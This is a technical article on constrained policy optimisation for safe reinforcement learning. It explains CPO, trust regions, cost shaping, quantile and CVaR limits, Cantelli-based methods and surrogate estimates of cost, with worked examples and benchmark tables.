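# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning: how the trust-region method works and what it costs in data

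## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods for training an agent, often a real or simulated robot, to do a task well while keeping some measure of its unsafe behaviour under a limit. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Constrained policy optimisation adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate.

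*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm that shares the family's name and is usually called CPO. Its motivating example is an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory. If the arm is free to try anything, it may damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

### States, actions and returns

A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a robot, it might be a list of joint angles and velocities. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as the force it applies at each joint. Taking one action and observing the result is one *environment step*, and an *episode* is a run of steps from a starting state to an end or a time limit. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Using probabilities lets the agent sometimes try a different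 action, which may turn out to be better.

After each step the agent receives a *reward*. It tries to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over time. This is usually a *discounted* return, in which a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Achiam and colleagues used a factor of 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than 1%. Discounting also keeps the total finite when there is no last step.

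The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, describes the *advantage* of an action as how much better it is, on average, than an action drawn at random from the policy. If a state has a value of 10 and an action there has an expected return of 12, the action's advantage is 2.

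In symbols, the agent in state $s_t$ draws action $a_t$ from the policy $\pi(a|s)$, lands in $s_{t+1}$ and collects the reward $R_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the expected return of the policy is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\big],$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything random in a run under $\pi$: the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for a run that starts in $s$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expectation for a run that starts in $s$ with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

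$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Averaged over the policy's own choices in a state, the advantage is always zero.

### Adding the limit

States, actions, rewards, a starting distribution and the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving from one state to the next together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A *constrained* Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, has in addition a cost function $C$, which assigns a number to each step just as the reward does, and a limit $d$. The cost return $J_C(\pi)$ is $J(\pi)$ with $C$ in place of $R$. The problem is then

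$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Value and advantage have cost versions, $V_C^\pi$ and $A_C^\pi$, defined in the same way but with cost in place of reward. The mathematics does not determine the limit $d$, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a number that people choose.

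An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state. With a limit on cost, the best policy may have to randomise, as a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right-hand state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which acts as a credit. Only the reward and cost of the first step count, and the limit is 0.

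Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. Always moving right breaks the limit, because its average cost of 0.75 exceeds the average credit of 0.25. Never moving is feasible, but its expected reward is only 0.25. Moving right one time in three brings the expected cost to exactly 0 and the expected reward to 0.5, twice that of the best feasible fixed rule. The best mixture depends on how often the agent starts on the left, so no single policy is best for every starting point.

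### When a computer can solve the problem exactly

If the states are few and someone can write down every transition probability, linear programming finds the best feasible policy. The trick is to stop treating the policy as the unknown and to solve for how often the agent takes each action in each state. Write $\nu(s,a)$ for that share of the agent's time, discounted in the same way as the reward. Expected return becomes a weighted sum,

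$$(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)R(s,a),$$

with $R(s,a)$ the average reward for that pair, and the cost return is the same sum with $C$ in place of $R$. Both are linear in $\nu$. The shares cannot be negative, and they have to balance in every state:

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\nu(s',a')P(s|s',a').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. In words, the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. Maximising a linear sum under linear conditions is a routine computation, and dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ turns the answer back into a policy. (Randomising helps here too. Deciding whether any policy *without* randomness meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient general method for it.)

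This program doesn't work for a robot, for two reasons. First, it has one unknown for every state-action pair, and there are too many pairs. The simplest agent that Achiam and colleagues trained, a point that moves on a plane, has 9 numbers in its state and 2 in its action, so dividing each into just ten levels gives $10^{11}$ pairs. Their simple humanoid has 102 and 10, which gives $10^{112}$. Second, the balance condition needs $P$, which nobody can write down for a machine moving around in the physical world. Engineers can run the machine and record what happens, so practical methods have to work from these samples.

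### Learning by policy gradient

Most of those methods give up on the best possible policy and look for a good one within a family, typically the policies that a neural network of fixed shape can represent. The network takes in the state and puts out a probability distribution over actions. Its adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, determine the behaviour, and training means changing them a little at a time in the direction that raises expected return:

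$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_{\theta_k}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The direction $\nabla_\theta J$ is the *policy gradient*.

It may seem that computing this direction would need $P$ as well, but it doesn't. The probability of a whole episode is a product of two sorts of factor: those that belong to the environment and those that belong to the policy. Take the logarithm and the product becomes a sum. Changing $\theta$ does nothing to the environment's terms, so they drop out of the gradient. What remains is an average that an agent can estimate from $N$ recorded episodes:

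$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t).$$

Each term pushes the probability of an action up if its advantage was positive and down if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In practice, algorithms estimate the advantage, usually with the help of a second neural network that learns the values of states.

But the estimate holds only at the parameters that produced the data. After one step, the policy visits different states, and the old data no longer describes its performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, warns that a programmer can keep improving the training objective on one batch of data without limit while the agent's actual performance collapses, and that this is what usually happens. The damage can last because the ruined policy then has to gather the next batch. If an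 update makes a walking robot fall over immediately, for example, the next batch will contain very little data about walking.

### The trust region

Making $\alpha$ small only partly helps, because the distance between two policies' parameters is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Suppose a policy has two actions and one parameter, and picks the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 2 raises that probability from 50% to 88%. An equal step from 6 to 8 raises it only from 99.8% to 99.97%, which would be hard to notice in the agent's behaviour.

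*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures the difference between the two distributions themselves. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to an outcome, averaged over outcomes drawn from one of them. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. It is not quite a distance, since swapping the distributions generally changes the result. It is about 0.33 for the first step above and about 0.0015 for the second, more than 200 times smaller.

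A *trust region* is the set of new policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states the agent visited, stays below a small number $\delta$. Within this region, data from the current policy is still a reasonable basis for judging the new one. Each update picks the policy in the region that looks best on the data. The agent then collects new data with that policy, and the next update uses a trust region around it. Achiam and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.01, which lets the two-action policy move an action's probability from 50% to at most about 57%. Because the limit applies to the average over states, the policy can change more in some states if it changes less in others.

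The trust-region method takes its name and standard form in reinforcement learning from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). Sham Kakade and John Langford had already addressed the problem of step size in 2002 by blending a small share of a new policy into the old one, and they proved a lower bound on the improvement from each blend. Blended policies are clumsy to work with, and few people use them. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, with a penalty that grows with the divergence between the old and new policies. Following this bound exactly would never make the policy worse, but the steps would be tiny. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence, which allows larger steps but means the proof no longer fully applies.

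The resulting algorithm, TRPO, learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games from the screen image, mostly with steady improvement. According to OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, it avoids the collapse in performance that a single bad step can cause. TRPO does not take cost into account, so CPO keeps its trust region and adds the condition that the new policy's estimated cost return must stay within $d$. Lagrangian methods instead subtract cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from reward.

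### A worked case: the Circle task

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on tasks including a simple one in which an agent on a flat plane earns reward for running round a wide circle. A straight strip, narrower than the circle, runs through the middle, and each step the agent spends outside the strip incurs a cost of 1. No walls keep the agent inside the strip, so the cost is the only consequence of leaving it.

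With position $(x,y)$, velocity $(v_x,v_y)$, distance $r$ from the centre and circle radius $r_0$, the two functions are

$$R=\frac{x v_y-y v_x}{1+|r-r_0|},\qquad C=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>x_{\text{lim}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The top of the reward fraction grows with speed around the centre and with distance from it. The bottom shrinks the reward as the agent strays from the circle. The settings differed between the three agents, and the last column follows from the geometry:

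| Agent | Circle radius | Strip half-width | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Share of circle outside the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 50–65 | 89% |
| Ant (four-legged) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 500 | 81% |
| Humanoid | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 84% |

The point agent earns $15u$ per step by running round the circle at speed $u$, and no other path at that speed earns as much. But an agent that does whole laps at a steady pace is outside the strip for 89% of its steps. In a 50-step episode, this policy, which is the best for reward alone, incurs about 45 units of cost, or roughly 40 after discounting, which is about eight times the limit of 5.

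The best feasible path runs up one edge of the strip and down the other, but it yields little reward. At the same speed, the agent receives at most $2.5u$ per step along an edge, at the points where the edge meets the circle, and under $0.2u$ halfway between them. It receives the full $15u$ only on the short arcs at the top and bottom, where the circle passes through the strip. Every update based on reward alone therefore pushes the agent outwards across the line. When Achiam and colleagues ran plain TRPO on the task, without the constraint, the agent learned to break the limit. Safety-Gymnasium, a later suite of safety benchmarks, includes the task as *Circle*, in versions with no boundaries, two boundaries and four.

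An agent that learns to keep to the strip by trial and error takes unsafe actions along the way, because at the start it cannot know where it will incur a cost. It also needs data, measured in environment steps, before its policy is any good.

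## Writing the safety requirement as a cost and a limit

Before training starts, someone has to decide what counts as cost, how long to keep adding it up and how large a total to allow. The Circle task reflects one set of choices, but others would have been just as legitimate and would have produced different agents.

The simplest cost, as in Circle, is an indicator, which is 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used indicators in Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks, where a robot incurs a cost when, for example, it enters a hazardous area, touches a fragile vase or runs into a moving object. In their experiments, the cost is still 1 if two of these happen on the same step. A graded cost can carry more information. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, used one that rises smoothly as a robot nears a hazard. In a harder task, where hitting an obstacle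 ends the episode, they added a cost for each collision equal to the number of steps remaining. Without it, a robot could have kept its total cost down by crashing early.

Ray and colleagues added up cost over whole episodes of 1,000 steps, without discounting, and set the limit at 25, so an agent that meets the limit does something unsafe on at most 2.5% of its steps, on average. Achiam and colleagues discounted cost at the same rate as reward, which makes their limits harder to interpret. A step outside the strip at the end of the humanoid's 1,000-step episode counts about 1/150 as much as one at the start, though it is hard to think of a real accident that would matter so much less because it happened late.

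The person who sets the limit should be able to interpret it. In Gather, another of the 2017 tasks, the agent receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The limit for the point agent was 0.1, or about one bomb in every ten episodes. When costs are never negative, a limit of zero forbids any cost in any episode, and a limit this strict calls for a different kind of update.

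### A limit or a penalty

A designer could avoid constraints by multiplying cost by a fixed weight $\lambda$, subtracting the result from reward and training on the difference. Achiam and colleagues tried this on the ant version of Circle, using plain TRPO and weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the agents maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, they avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A weight between 1 and 5 may work well, but finding it would mean training a series of agents, many of them unsafe.

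The geometry of the task suggests that the weight is hard to guess because the right value depends on how well the agent runs, which changes during training and isn't known beforehand. An ant that runs round the circle at speed $u$ earns $10u$ per step and spends 81% of its steps outside the strip, so the penalty takes away at least $0.81\lambda$ per step. A weight of 1 is a minor deduction for a fast ant, but a weight of 5 can outweigh anything an ant that can barely walk could earn, so the slow ant does better to stand still inside the strip.

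Ray and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can work out the right weight from a safety requirement and check it before training. They add that a fixed weight, even one that eventually leads to a safe policy, does not keep the agent within the limit during training. Safety requirements also tend to have a level of cost at which the system is safe enough, and reducing cost further brings no useful benefit. A limit marks that level, whereas a penalty leads the agent to keep giving up reward to reduce cost below it.

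Constrained methods still use weights internally, but the algorithm sets them. CPO computes a new weight at every update, and Lagrangian methods adjust theirs during training. The designer only has to choose the limit, which has a meaning outside the algorithm.

### When the cost function is wrong

A limit covers only what the cost function measures. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, a robot has to reach a series of targets in a scene that contains hazardous areas and a vase. Only the hazardous areas carry a cost, so an agent could knock the vase over and still finish with a cost of zero.

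The main objection to constraints as an approach to safety is that people can also get the cost function wrong, just as they sometimes write reward functions that look right but encourage the wrong behaviour. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that requirements become easier to learn and reuse if designers separate what the agent should do from what it should avoid. For example, when a robot switches to assembling a different product, designers can keep the cost for hitting a person even though the old assembly reward is of little use.

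The reply is reasonable, but much of the objection remains. A learned cost function can also be wrong, and Ray and colleagues did not test whether learned costs transfer to new tasks better than learned rewards. The clearer benefit of separating safety from the task is that an engineer can measure or tighten the safety requirement without changing the task.

### Adding predicted risk to the cost

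An indicator cost gives no warning. An agent running towards the edge of the strip incurs nothing until it crosses the line. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a second term,

$$C^+ = C + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. On the Circle task they looked 5 steps ahead for the point agent and 20 for the ant and the humanoid. They called this *cost shaping*. A small neural network supplies the estimate, and the algorithm retrains it at every iteration. If the network puts the risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on three successive steps towards the line, the agent incurs those amounts on steps where the plain cost is 0. Cost then rises gradually near the boundary, and more of the agent's actions carry information about how to lower it.

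The extra term also works as a safety margin. Because $\Delta$ is never negative, the shaped cost return is at least as large as the true one, so a policy that keeps the shaped return within $d$ also keeps the true return within $d$. CPO needs some margin because each update relies on approximations. When Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost with and without shaping, they found that shaping made up for almost all of the approximation error, though CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it.

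Most of the learning curves in "Constrained Policy Optimization" that compare CPO with other methods plot the shaped cost, because that is the cost the algorithm limited. When Ray and colleagues tested CPO two years later, they left out the predictor, so their version lacked the safety margin it provided.

### What a limit on the average allows

CPO limits expected cost, which is an average over episodes. Kim and Oh illustrate the weakness of limiting an average with two policies whose costs have the same mean but different spreads. Both policies meet the same limit on the mean, but if the task fails whenever an episode's total cost passes some level, the policy with the wider spread fails more often. The imaginary policies below all have an average cost of 20 per episode, within a limit of 25.

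| Policy | Cost per episode | Average | Chance of exceeding 25 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Uneven | 18 in 90% of episodes, 38 in 10% | 20 | 10% | 38 |
| Rare disaster | 0 in 98% of episodes, 1,000 in 2% | 20 | 2% | 400 |

Limiting the average does offer some protection. If an episode's cost is never negative and averages at most 25, then at most 2.5% of episodes can reach 1,000, because a larger share would push the average over 25. If a cost of 1,000 represents a serious accident, 2.5% may be far too many. The designer could lower the limit, but the guarantee improves slowly. To be sure that no more than 1% of episodes reach 25, the average has to be 0.25 or less.

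Another option is to limit the probability of exceeding a threshold. Write $C_{\text{ep}}$ for the total cost of one episode. The requirement is then

$$P(C_{\text{ep}}>d)\le\varepsilon.$$

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) points out that the chance of the cost exceeding $d$ is at most 5% exactly when the 95th percentile of cost is at most $d$. In finance, this percentile is called the *value at risk*.

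With a threshold of 25 and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the steady policy passes and the uneven one fails. The rare-disaster policy also passes, because the percentile does not depend on how bad the episodes beyond it are. The limit can also fail to restrain the agent within an episode, because further damage does not count against the limit once the total has passed the threshold.

The *conditional value at risk* is the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of episodes. Limiting it to 25 rules out both the uneven policy and the rare-disaster one. This limit is always at least as strict as the same limit on the matching percentile, because the average cost of the worst 5% cannot be lower than the lowest cost among them.

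A designer can also set a limit for every state, so that the expected cost of the next action is at most $d$ wherever the agent is. Safe steps then cannot offset a dangerous one. But this limit covers only immediate cost. A car heading for a wall at full speed incurs no cost until it hits the wall, when it is too late to brake. A limit on every state therefore needs a cost that includes future danger, as the shaped cost does.

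### Estimating the tail during training

Averages are convenient because an episode's cost is a sum over steps, so an algorithm can use the advantage to estimate how each action affects the average. A percentile is harder. If $q$ is the percentile, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta q=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F(q)}{f(q)},$$

where $F(q)$ is the probability that an episode costs at most $q$, and $f(q)$ is the density of episodes that cost almost exactly $q$. An agent can estimate the top of the fraction from samples, much as it estimates a policy gradient. The bottom is difficult to estimate without prior knowledge of the environment. Li and colleagues leave it out and use the rest in a Lagrangian method. Since the density is positive, the gradient still points the right way, though its length is wrong.

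A designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to any episode that exceeds the threshold, and 0 to the rest, and use CPO to limit the average cost. This limits the probability of exceeding the threshold exactly, but when $\varepsilon$ is small, almost every episode has a cost of 0, so the agent needs a great many episodes to learn anything from this cost.

Kim and Oh took a shortcut in TRC, an extension of CPO that limits conditional value at risk. They assumed that episode costs follow a normal distribution, for which the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ depends only on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

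$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma.$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Kim and Oh used the worst 12.5% of outcomes, which makes the multiplier on $\sigma$ about 1.65. To compute $\sigma$, the algorithm trains an extra neural network to estimate the expected square of the cost. Kim and Oh derived an upper bound on the conditional value at risk of a new policy. They dropped the term that grows with the difference between the new and current policies, and relied on a trust region to keep that difference small.

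Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's Goal task with three robots and five training runs each. The limit on the average of the worst 12.5% of outcomes was 0.025 per step. TRC's average was 0.016 to 0.019, and CPO's was 0.041 to 0.058, even though they had tried CPO with three different limits on the mean and reported the best result. But they calculated these figures with the same formula, which assumes a normal distribution. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the multiplier on the standard deviation can be as high as $\sqrt7$, or 2.65, which would put TRC at about 0.025 to 0.028, at or slightly over the limit.

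Kim and Oh also trained policies in simulation for the Jackal, a wheeled robot, and ran them on the real machine for ten episodes each without further training. TRC's policy never hit an obstacle, while CPO's did in 4 of its 10 episodes. WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that limits the same tail, had no collisions either, but its total reward was slightly negative, against 12.5 for TRC. Ten episodes is a small sample, since a policy that crashes in one episode out of four would still avoid crashing in all ten about 6% of the time.

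### A bound that holds for any distribution

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, do without the normal assumption. Their algorithm, VaR-CPO, limits the probability of exceeding a threshold by means of Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and any threshold $t$ above the mean:

$$P(C_{\text{ep}}\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(t-\mu)^2}.$$

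Suppose a policy's episodes cost 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 25. The bound on the probability of reaching the threshold is $25/(25+225)=0.1$. The mean and standard deviation alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy whose episodes cost $8\tfrac13$ with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1 has exactly this mean and standard deviation, and it reaches the threshold 10% of the time.

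If the designer demands a probability of at most 0.01, the policy fails, because the bound falls to 0.01 only at a threshold of $10+5\sqrt{99}$, or about 60. A normally distributed variable with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed 25 only 0.13% of the time, well within the limit. Because the bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, the method can reject policies that are in fact safe enough. To pass at 25 with the same mean, this policy would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 5.

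Rearranged, the requirement is

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(t-\mu)^2.$$

To estimate $\sigma$, the algorithm needs the average of the squared episode cost. A running total of the cost lets it write this square as a sum over steps, because when the total $y$ grows by $c$, its square grows by $2yc+c^2$. For example, three steps that cost 1 each add 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, the square of 3. VaR-CPO adds the running total to the state and treats these increments as a separate cost, which CPO can handle. The inequality does not apply when the mean is above the threshold, where a higher mean would even make the formula easier to satisfy. In that case, the algorithm first brings the mean down with an ordinary CPO constraint.

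The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported zero constraint violations during training in environments where the agent could meet the limit. It used two simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps on one of them, IcyLake. In September, Tangri and Calliess retitled the paper *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, renamed the algorithm Canary, and expanded the tests to 30 runs on each of three tasks.

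In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach targets while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The chance of exceeding the threshold had to stay within 2%. The comparison included CPO, with a cost of 1 for each episode over the threshold, and CVaR-CPO, which limits conditional value at risk using a learned distribution of costs. These are the averages over the second half of training:

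| Task (threshold) | Method | Episodes over the threshold | Runs within the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (150) | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal (100) | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
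| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary stayed within the limit in 82 of its 90 runs, more than either of the others, but it earned the least reward of the three on every task. Those 82 runs could still have included violations, because the figures leave out the first half of training and the limit allowed a run to exceed the threshold in one episode out of fifty.

Much of the safety came from how loose Cantelli's inequality is. To guarantee at most a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, it requires the mean to lie at least 7 standard deviations below the threshold. The median run ended 6.1 standard deviations below it on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. These runs broke the constraint that the algorithm was trying to enforce, but most still met the designer's 2% limit. A normal distribution can badly underestimate the risk this far into the tail. It would put the chance of exceeding the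 threshold at around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, but the real rates were about two million times and 30,000 times higher.

### Comparing costs with a reference

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether recent episode costs still resemble a spread the designer has defined as acceptable in advance, rather than estimating the tail directly. The algorithm first divides each episode's cost by the limit and sets anything above 1 to 1. The reference spread consists of a share of episodes at exactly 0, a tolerated share at 1 (the violations) and a smooth curve for those in between. The default curve has a mean of 2/7, so with a limit of 25 the in-between episodes should cost about 7 on average.

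The kernelised Stein discrepancy measures how far the in-between episodes depart from the curve, using only the sampled costs and the curve's formula. The algorithm adds any excess of violations over the reference and any shortfall of cost-free episodes, multiplies the total by a weight, and then adds the risk already present in the reference. As long as the result is within a set budget, the agent takes steps that raise reward. Otherwise it takes recovery steps, which lower cost and ignore reward. SteinGate uses CPO for the updates.

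Chemingui and colleagues trained each method on Safety-Gymnasium for 10 million environment steps, with a cost limit of 25 and six runs per task. During the last fifth of training, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes within the limit on PointGoal1, compared with 25.8% for plain CPO. On CarGoal1, the same task with a wheeled robot, the shares were 99.8% and 25.7%. SteinGate's return in those episodes was roughly half of CPO's (9.8 against 19.2 on the first task and 12.7 against 22.9 on the second). EVO, which fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs, was about as safe as SteinGate, but its returns were only 3.7 and 3.2. On two Circle tasks, SteinGate kept over 99% of episodes within the limit, compared with 78% and 58% for CPO, and its return was only 2% and 8% lower than CPO's.

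Part of the gap reflects different goals. CPO only had to keep the average at or below 25, and a policy whose average sits at the limit is likely to exceed it in many episodes. But CPO's average also exceeded the limit, most clearly on CarGoal1.

SteinGate caps each episode's cost at the limit, so its check treats an episode with a cost of 26 the same as one with a cost of 1,000. For the rare-disaster policy, the check would record a 2% violation rate but not how severe the violations were. Chemingui and colleagues report that violations became less severe as well as less frequent, but the check doesn't require lower severity.

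## Predicting the effect of a policy change from data already collected

Once a safety requirement is expressed as a cost and a limit, an algorithm can check the current policy by running it and averaging the cost of its episodes. But each update has to choose among many untried policies. Running them all would take too long, and some would be unsafe, so the algorithm has to predict each one's cost return from data collected with the current policy.

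### Why old data is a poor guide to a new policy

Estimating one policy's return from another policy's data is called *off-policy evaluation*. The textbook method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded episodes. If the candidate $\pi'$ would produce some episode twice as often as the current policy $\pi$, that episode counts double. The environment contributes the same factors to both probabilities, so they cancel, and the weight of an episode of $H$ steps is a product of one ratio per step:

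$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The weighted average is right on average, but the product can vary enormously from episode to episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a task with one state and two actions. The recorded policy picks between the actions at random, and the candidate always picks the first. Any episode that contains the second action gets a weight of zero. If episodes last 50 steps, as they can in the point agent's Circle task, only about one in $10^{15}$ has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about $10^{15}$. The task is so simple that a modest amount of data on each action would be enough to work out the candidate's cost.

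*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives figures for a milder case. The variance of the weights is 2.8 for episodes of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. Even with 100,000 simulated episodes, the measured variance was wrongly lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the episodes that carry most of the weight were too rare to appear. An estimate that uses these weights can therefore look precise when it is badly wrong.

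Achiam and colleagues cite Jiang and Li (2015) on this difficulty. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li report that the existing general methods had either high variance or a bias that nobody could control. Their own estimator is unbiased and can have much lower variance, but they also proved that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Learning the candidate's value function would avoid the long product, but Achiam and colleagues rule this out as too demanding because every candidate would need a new value function.

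Importance sampling works when the two policies are close. Jiang and Xie note that the product of the ratios stays moderate if no ratio exceeds 1 by more than about $1/H$. For example, with ratios of at most 1.02 over 50 steps, no weight can exceed 2.7. A trust-region method only considers candidates near the current policy, so its predictions only need to be accurate there.

### From an exact identity to a usable estimate

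The derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford used in 2002. Suppose the agent runs the new policy $\pi'$ and someone adds up the old policy's cost advantages, $A_C^\pi(s,a)$, for the actions it takes. The expected total is exactly the difference between the two cost returns:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_C^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This holds because each advantage is the average of $C_t+\gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_C^\pi(s_t)$. Over a whole run of the new policy, the costs $C_t$ add up to $J_C(\pi')$. The value of every state after the first is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so these values cancel. Only $-V_C^\pi(s_0)$ remains, and its average over starting states is $-J_C(\pi)$.

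Next, group the steps by state. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ under $\pi$. The identity becomes

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The advantages are defined for the current policy, so they can be estimated from its data. But the average is over the states and actions that the candidate policy would produce.

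The algorithm can easily correct for the difference in actions between the two policies. It multiplies the advantage of each recorded action by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$, which turns an average over the current policy's actions into an average over the candidate's. If the current policy takes some action 20% of the time and the candidate would take it 30% of the time, the algorithm multiplies that action's advantage by 1.5. It can compute both probabilities from the policies themselves, without running the candidate.

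The states are harder, because working out where the candidate would take the agent requires the transition probabilities $P$. The method avoids this by using the current policy's states instead, that is, by putting $d^\pi$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$. This is the only approximation in the derivation. Write $\omega(s,a)$ for the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$. The *surrogate* for the cost return is then

$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega(s,a)\,A_C^\pi(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma},$$

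where the average is over states drawn from $d^\pi$ and actions drawn from the current policy.

The reward surrogate, $L(\pi')$, uses the same formula with the reward return and reward advantage. CPO's update selects the policy with the highest $L(\pi')$ among those with $L_C(\pi')\le d$ and an average KL divergence from the current policy of at most $\delta$. Later methods still use these surrogates. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for example, adopts them because evaluating arbitrary policies directly isn't feasible.

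Each term of the surrogate contains a single ratio, whereas importance sampling multiplies together one ratio for every step of the episode. The drawback is that the advantage measures the effect of trying one new action and then returning to the old policy, but the agent will follow the new policy at every step.

### Why the estimate is good for small changes

A small example shows how this goes wrong. An agent takes two steps, each left or right, and incurs a cost of 1 only if it goes right both times. If it goes right with probability $q$ at each step, its expected cost is $q^2$, ignoring discounting, which doesn't matter over two steps. The current policy has $q=0.5$, so its expected cost is 0.25.

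At the first step, going right raises the expected cost from 0.25 to 0.5, so its advantage is 0.25, and the advantage of going left is −0.25. After one step to the right, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. After a step to the left, nothing the agent does can incur a cost. The current policy reaches the dangerous middle state half the time, so the surrogate for a new policy is

$$0.25+0.25(2q-1)+0.5\times0.5(2q-1)=q-0.25.$$

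| Chance of going right | Predicted cost | True cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (current policy) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
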